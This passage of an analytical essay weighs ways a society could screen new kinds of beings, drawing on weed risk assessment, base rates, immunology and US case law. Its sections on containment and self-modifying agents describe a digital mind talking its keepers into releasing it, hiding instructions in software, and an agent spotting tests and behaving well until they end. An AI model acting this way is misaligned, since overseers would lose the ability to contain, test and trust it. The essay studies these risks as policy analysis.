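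Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, tested the system on 158 species whose behaviour in Florida they already knew. With a second screen for doubtful cases, it met all the accuracy levels they had set. Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, reviewed tests on islands and continents, in temperate and tropical climates, and reported that the system correctly rejected 90 per cent of major invaders and correctly accepted 70 per cent of non-invaders. The other 30 per cent include plants that it sent for further evaluation rather than rejecting outright.

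These figures may overstate how well the systems work. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, lists several ways such tests can go wrong. Researchers may test a system on plants from the same group used to design it. They may know in advance which plants are weeds, which makes it easy to answer doubtful questions the right way. They often describe a plant as it grows in the country it has invaded, where it has escaped its natural enemies, although a border official would have to judge it from its behaviour in its native range. And some plants take hundreds of years to become invasive, so a species counted as harmless today may become a weed later.

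Lonsdale makes the more basic objection that a plant's own traits only partly determine whether it invades. Where it arrives, how many arrive and luck also matter, so an assessment of the plant alone misses most of what determines invasion. He quotes an ecologist who called attempts at prediction "futile".

All these problems would be worse for a shield. Botanists have centuries of records of plants that became weeds, but there are no comparable records of digital minds or posthumans that became dangerous. The designers of a questionnaire about them would have to guess which answers should count against an applicant.

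### What happens when danger is rare?

Even if the figures are right, a screen this accurate makes many mistakes when few of the kinds it examines are dangerous. Suppose 10,000 new kinds of being apply for admission and 100 of them are dangerous. A screen that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous kinds and accepts 70 per cent of the harmless ones would refuse 90 dangerous kinds and up to 2,970 harmless ones. Up to about 97 per cent of the kinds it refused would be harmless, and it would still admit 10 dangerous ones.

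This is called the base-rate effect, where the base rate is the proportion of dangerous cases in the whole group. Carey Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Jim Fortune applied it to weeds in a 1999 paper, *When to Ignore Advice*. Lonsdale restates their argument that most introduced plants never become pests, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Whether to follow the screen depends on how the harm of letting in a pest compares with the harm of losing a useful plant.

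In the example, the screen is worth following only if admitting a dangerous kind does between 33 and 693 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. The screen refuses 33 harmless kinds for each dangerous one it stops (2,970 ÷ 90), so below 33 it is better to ignore it and admit everyone. It admits 693 harmless kinds for each dangerous one it misses (6,930 ÷ 10), so above 693 it is better to refuse everyone.

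Both figures change with the base rate, which people seldom know. *Studies on Weed Risk Assessment* (Smith, 1999) cites estimates that between 0.1 and 0.23 per cent of plants imported into Australia become weeds. But 13 per cent of 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia as pasture became weeds. The same screen would give the following results.

| Dangerous kinds in 10,000 | Share of refused kinds that are harmless | Admit everyone if the cost ratio is below | Refuse everyone if the cost ratio is above |
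|---|---|---|---|
| **23** | 99% | 145 | about 3,000 |
| **100** | 97% | 33 | 693 |
| **1,300** | 69% | 2.2 | 47 |

Paul Pheloung, who helped design the Australian system, confirmed with Caley and Lonsdale that the probability of a plant with a given score being a weed depends heavily on the base rate of weeds. A later review, *Weed risk assessment*, concludes that such systems are usually not accurate enough, given how rare weeds are, even after counting the costs and benefits of each decision.

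Australia might still be right to use its screen, because the country usually loses very little by refusing a harmless plant. Fewer than 1 per cent of the 463 pasture plants turned out to be useful without also becoming weeds, although people had chosen them for their usefulness. If 1 per cent of the 2,970 harmless kinds in the example would have been useful, the screen keeps out about 30 useful plants along with 90 weeds. Weeds were costing Australian farming more than 3.3 billion dollars a year in the 1990s, so keeping out both groups is probably better than admitting both.

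The same tradeoff looks much worse when the applicants are people. A plant loses nothing by staying in its own country, but a digital mind that a shield refuses may lose its life, which matters to it whether or not anyone else finds it useful. Each of the 2,970 mistakes would then mean refusing an innocent kind of being, with perhaps millions of members.

A miss that nobody could recover from changes the calculation again. If any of the 100 dangerous kinds would destroy everything, and the screen has a separate 90 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all of them is

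0.9^100,

or about 1 in 38,000. The shield could use four different screens and refuse any kind that failed one of them. If the screens made their mistakes independently, they would miss only one dangerous kind in 10,000 and would have about a 99 per cent chance of catching all 100. But only 24 per cent of harmless kinds would pass all four. In practice the screens would probably share some mistaken idea about what danger looks like, so they would do worse than this.

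The risk of a fatal mistake therefore pushes a cautious society towards refusing nearly everyone, but only in a group whose members could do fatal harm. Wrongly allowing a colour-blind man's antenna, for example, would not be an irrecoverable mistake. Before screening anyone, a shield's designers could identify the applicants who could cause a disaster too large or too fast to stop, and admit the rest under ordinary law.

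### Reacting to damage

The shield could also drop the advance screening and wait for signs of harm. In 1994 the American immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system works in a similar way, by responding to danger. Cells that are damaged or die violently release alarm signals, which prompt other cells to start an immune response. The usual view was that the immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body, but Matzinger pointed out that it ordinarily tolerates food, helpful gut bacteria and, during pregnancy, a fetus, all of which are foreign. It also doesn't attack the new proteins a body makes at puberty.

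Later work supported part of this. In 2003, for example, researchers identified uric acid from dying cells as one such signal. But critics argued that foreignness also matters. Charles Janeway and Ruslan Medzhitov emphasised the receptors that recognise microbes directly, so the body can respond to a bacterium before it has done much damage. In 2000 Adam Bingaman, Christian Larsen and colleagues gave grafts to mice that lacked the immune cells to reject them, waited for the surgical wounds to heal, and then supplied the cells. The mice rejected the grafts even though the obvious source of damage had gone. Critics also complained that "danger" is too elastic, because a supporter can always suppose that some unseen damage set off the response.

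The immune system probably responds to both foreignness and damage, and a shield would share the weakness of each approach. A defence that attacks anything foreign also attacks harmless things, such as transplanted organs, while one that waits for damage gives an attacker time. It might notice mirror bacteria, for instance, only after they had begun to destroy tissue.

How much time is left depends on how fast the threat grows. If the replicators' numbers double in a time T, and the shield notices them when they have consumed a fraction x of what they can eat, the time remaining is

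T × log₂(1/x).

Suppose the shield notices them at one part in a million. Replicators that doubled every 100 seconds, about the copying time Freitas estimated, would leave it about 33 minutes. If they doubled every day, it would have about 20 days. If a line of altered humans somehow doubled every 25-year generation, it would have about 500 years. Waiting for damage is therefore reckless with the fastest replicators but quite safe with the altered humans, at least if the damage comes from growing numbers.

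Damage also signals a problem without identifying who caused it. After a deep injury to one eye, the immune system sometimes attacks the other, healthy eye, because the injury has exposed immune cells to eye proteins they don't normally encounter. A shield that detected a power failure and attacked the nearest digital mind would make the same mistake. It would need evidence about the cause, which also takes time to gather.

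### Punishing acts, and only acts

Human law has long had a way to avoid condemning people for what they are, which is to punish conduct instead. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court considered a state law that made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer had noticed scars and needle marks on Lawrence Robinson's arms, and the jury could convict him without finding that he had used any drug in California. The Court struck the law down as cruel and unusual punishment, saying that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. The state could still punish people for buying, selling, possessing or using drugs.

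Under this principle, a shield could not punish an altered human for having altered genes or an emulation for being an emulation, but it could act against either for breaking into a power station. Rules about conduct would be enough for most enhanced people, because they can understand a law and have something to lose, and police can usually find them after a crime.

However, *Robinson* limits punishment, not prevention. The Court accepted that a state might require addicts to have treatment, and confine them for it. A shield's operators could likewise say that they were protecting everyone from a digital mind, not punishing it. Quarantine suggests a reasonable limit on such protection. It can hold people who have done nothing wrong, but only on evidence of a danger and only while that danger lasts, and it doesn't permit killing them.

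A rule about acts can also become a rule about status if some people can't avoid the act. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Court upheld an alcoholic's fine for being drunk in public, because the fine punished his behaviour and not his condition. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), it allowed a city to punish people for camping on public land even if they had nowhere else to sleep. The majority thought the city was forbidding an act, but the dissenting judges thought it was punishing homelessness, because everyone has to sleep.

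A digital mind would be especially vulnerable to laws that forbid something it can't avoid doing, because it always has to run on some computer. Suppose a law forbids any program to run without a licensed host, and no host will accept digital minds. The law forbids only an act and doesn't mention digital minds, but any digital mind that runs would break it. To judge whether a rule really concerns conduct, one has to ask whether a harmless member of the group could obey it.

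Conduct rules are also weak because they rely on deterrence. Deterrence doesn't work on a mindless replicator, which can't know about the law, or on someone who expects to win a war against the state and so doesn't fear its courts. And punishment comes after the act, so it is of little use if the first offence kills everyone.

### Building dangerous things in sealed laboratories

Drexler proposed a way to learn about dangerous things before they do harm. In *Engines of Creation* he describes a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, which plugs into a home computer. At its centre is a space no wider than a human hair, with room for millions of assemblers. The user moves atoms on a screen with a joystick, and a tiny mechanical arm makes the same moves with real atoms.

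Sensors form the outermost layer around this space, followed by a thick diamond shell, insulation, a small explosive charge, another shell and more sensors. Any attempt to break in or out sets off the charge, which heats the contents until nothing in them could survive, while the diamond shell holds in the blast. People could therefore build and study even voracious replicators. Drexler expected hobbyists and children to use the laboratories as well as engineers.

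A design could leave the laboratory after a public review of its safety. Other machines, which Drexler called limited assemblers, would then make the product outside the laboratory. They would make only what their programs allowed, and nobody could reprogram them without special tools. Drexler wrote that the pause between design and release would help people avoid "deadly surprises".

The stages in New Zealand's Act resemble this. Officials may approve an organism for development in containment, then for a field test in realistic conditions where people can still retrieve or destroy it, and only then for release. At each stage they learn something they could not have learned from a questionnaire.

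Containment suits replicators well, because they have no interests to harm and the dangerous part is a physical object. But Drexler's laboratory deliberately lets information out, and the design for a deadly replicator is information. A malicious user could perfect the design inside and wait for a chance to build it elsewhere. Drexler accepted that these laboratories could only delay the danger.

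The same channel makes a digital mind much harder to contain. A digital mind is a set of files, so unlike a replicator, it could leave through a cable. Its keepers could cut the cable, but then they would learn nothing from the mind. If they let it answer questions, it could try to persuade them to release it, or hide instructions in a useful piece of software. They could reduce the risk by allowing only short answers of a fixed form, but they would also learn less.

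The mind might also suffer in confinement, and an enhanced person certainly could. Locking up someone with altered genes to see what they do would be imprisonment without an offence. Testing an implant in a laboratory before anyone wears it raises no such objection, so containment is more acceptable for the parts than for the person.

People could test each new version of a self-modifying agent in isolation before it replaces the old one. This fails if the agent can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which a plant can't do. A screen that is 90 per cent accurate could be much less accurate when a clever agent is trying to pass it.

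### Four beings under four rules

The table compares these approaches with a limit on abilities.

| | Wait for damage | Punish acts | Contain and test | Limit abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast replicator** | Too late | No deterrent effect | Works for careful builders, not malicious ones | Necessary: no free copying in the wild |
| **Enhanced person** | Usually early enough | Usually sufficient | Acceptable for devices, not for people | Only for extreme powers, with the same limit on tools |
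| **Digital mind** | Early enough if it can't copy itself freely | Works if it has something to lose and others can identify it | Leaky, and possibly cruel | Necessary for copying and for access to critical systems |
| **Self-modifying agent** | Too late if it hides its aims until it is strong | Misses a change of goals that has not yet led to an act | Works for each version unless it can fool the test | Necessary for changes to its goals or off-switch |

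Only the case in the first row clearly needs a rule that applies before anyone builds the thing. A replicator that can feed itself, copy itself in minutes and work without instructions leaves no time for a trial or an experiment in the open. Freitas's ban on foraging replicators would serve as such a rule if it also covered biological ones.

Ordinary law is enough for nearly all enhanced people. A society would need to set a limit in advance only for someone strong enough to defeat the people who enforce the law.

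Digital minds fall between the two, and their danger depends heavily on small differences in their circumstances. If an emulation can make a copy only when two independent computer owners each enter a key, police can respond to its crimes much as they would to a human suspect's. If each emulation can instead copy itself every day without permission, a group that starts at one-millionth of the number its computers can hold will fill them in about 20 days. Both cases involve the same kind of mind, so a ban on digital minds would cover both, while a limit on copying without keys would apply only to the second.

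The self-modifying agent is a hard case because its worst changes may be invisible. Suppose it gives up its concern for human life on Monday and does nothing unusual until Friday. A rule about conduct would not apply until Friday, but a rule against being able to change its own goals without a new inspection would apply on Monday. An emulation that wanted to edit itself to stop gambling would need an exception to the second rule, which it might get by showing that the edit could not affect how it treats others.

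### When does a limit on ability become a ban on a kind?

A capability rule doesn't mention kinds, but it can still exclude an entire kind, most obviously when every member has the forbidden ability. A law against "any mind that someone could copy" would forbid all digital minds on ordinary computers, however slow or gentle. But a law against minds that can copy themselves without anyone's permission would let digital minds comply by accepting a lock that prevents this.

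A rule restricts conduct rather than kind if a harmless member of the kind could obey it and remain what it is. A fast emulation can run more slowly, and a modified person can switch off one function of an implant. But a replicator that stops replicating is just a machine, so a limit on replication is a ban on replicators. That seems acceptable because a mindless machine loses nothing. If the machines had minds, their makers could at least leave them running and remove only their ability to copy themselves.

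Rules about potential abilities are especially likely to cover more and more over time, because anyone with enough training might learn to make a weapon, and almost any computer program could become dangerous after enough editing. A useful limit has to depend on how much work it would take to make the being dangerous. Drexler's limited assemblers were meant to be very hard to convert, so he could treat them differently from free ones. A replicator deserves less trust if anyone could remove its safety counter in an afternoon.

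Proof can be an even greater obstacle. A rule may admit any being that can show it lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, but some things are almost impossible to show. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that an emulation will misuse its access in fewer than one in p situations, and tests it in n independent situations without a failure. The regulator needs

n ≈ 3p.

About 3,000 tests are enough for a standard of one in 1,000, but the emulation needs three million for a standard of one in a million. A fast digital mind might complete that many, though it would have to spend much of its life on tests. An enhanced human never could, and neither could most ordinary humans, who are exempt from the test.

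New Zealand's regulator can refuse an organism because too little is known about its harms. That is reasonable with a plant, but under a shield with a very strict standard, the same power would exclude everything unfamiliar. A shield could avoid this by requiring more proof only as the possible harm gets larger. It could also admit a few members of a new kind under supervision first, since a small group is easier to watch and to stop. Lonsdale's point that the number of arriving plants affects whether an invasion succeeds also supports starting with a few.

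Kind would still have one legitimate use, which is to help decide what to inspect most closely. Officials have good reason to examine a new pasture grass more carefully than a new houseplant, since 13 per cent of one group of pasture plants became weeds. A shield might similarly inspect self-copying programs more often than people with new joints. Inspection would burden harmless programs, as it burdens travellers whom customs officers stop more often than others, but they could pass and be allowed to continue.
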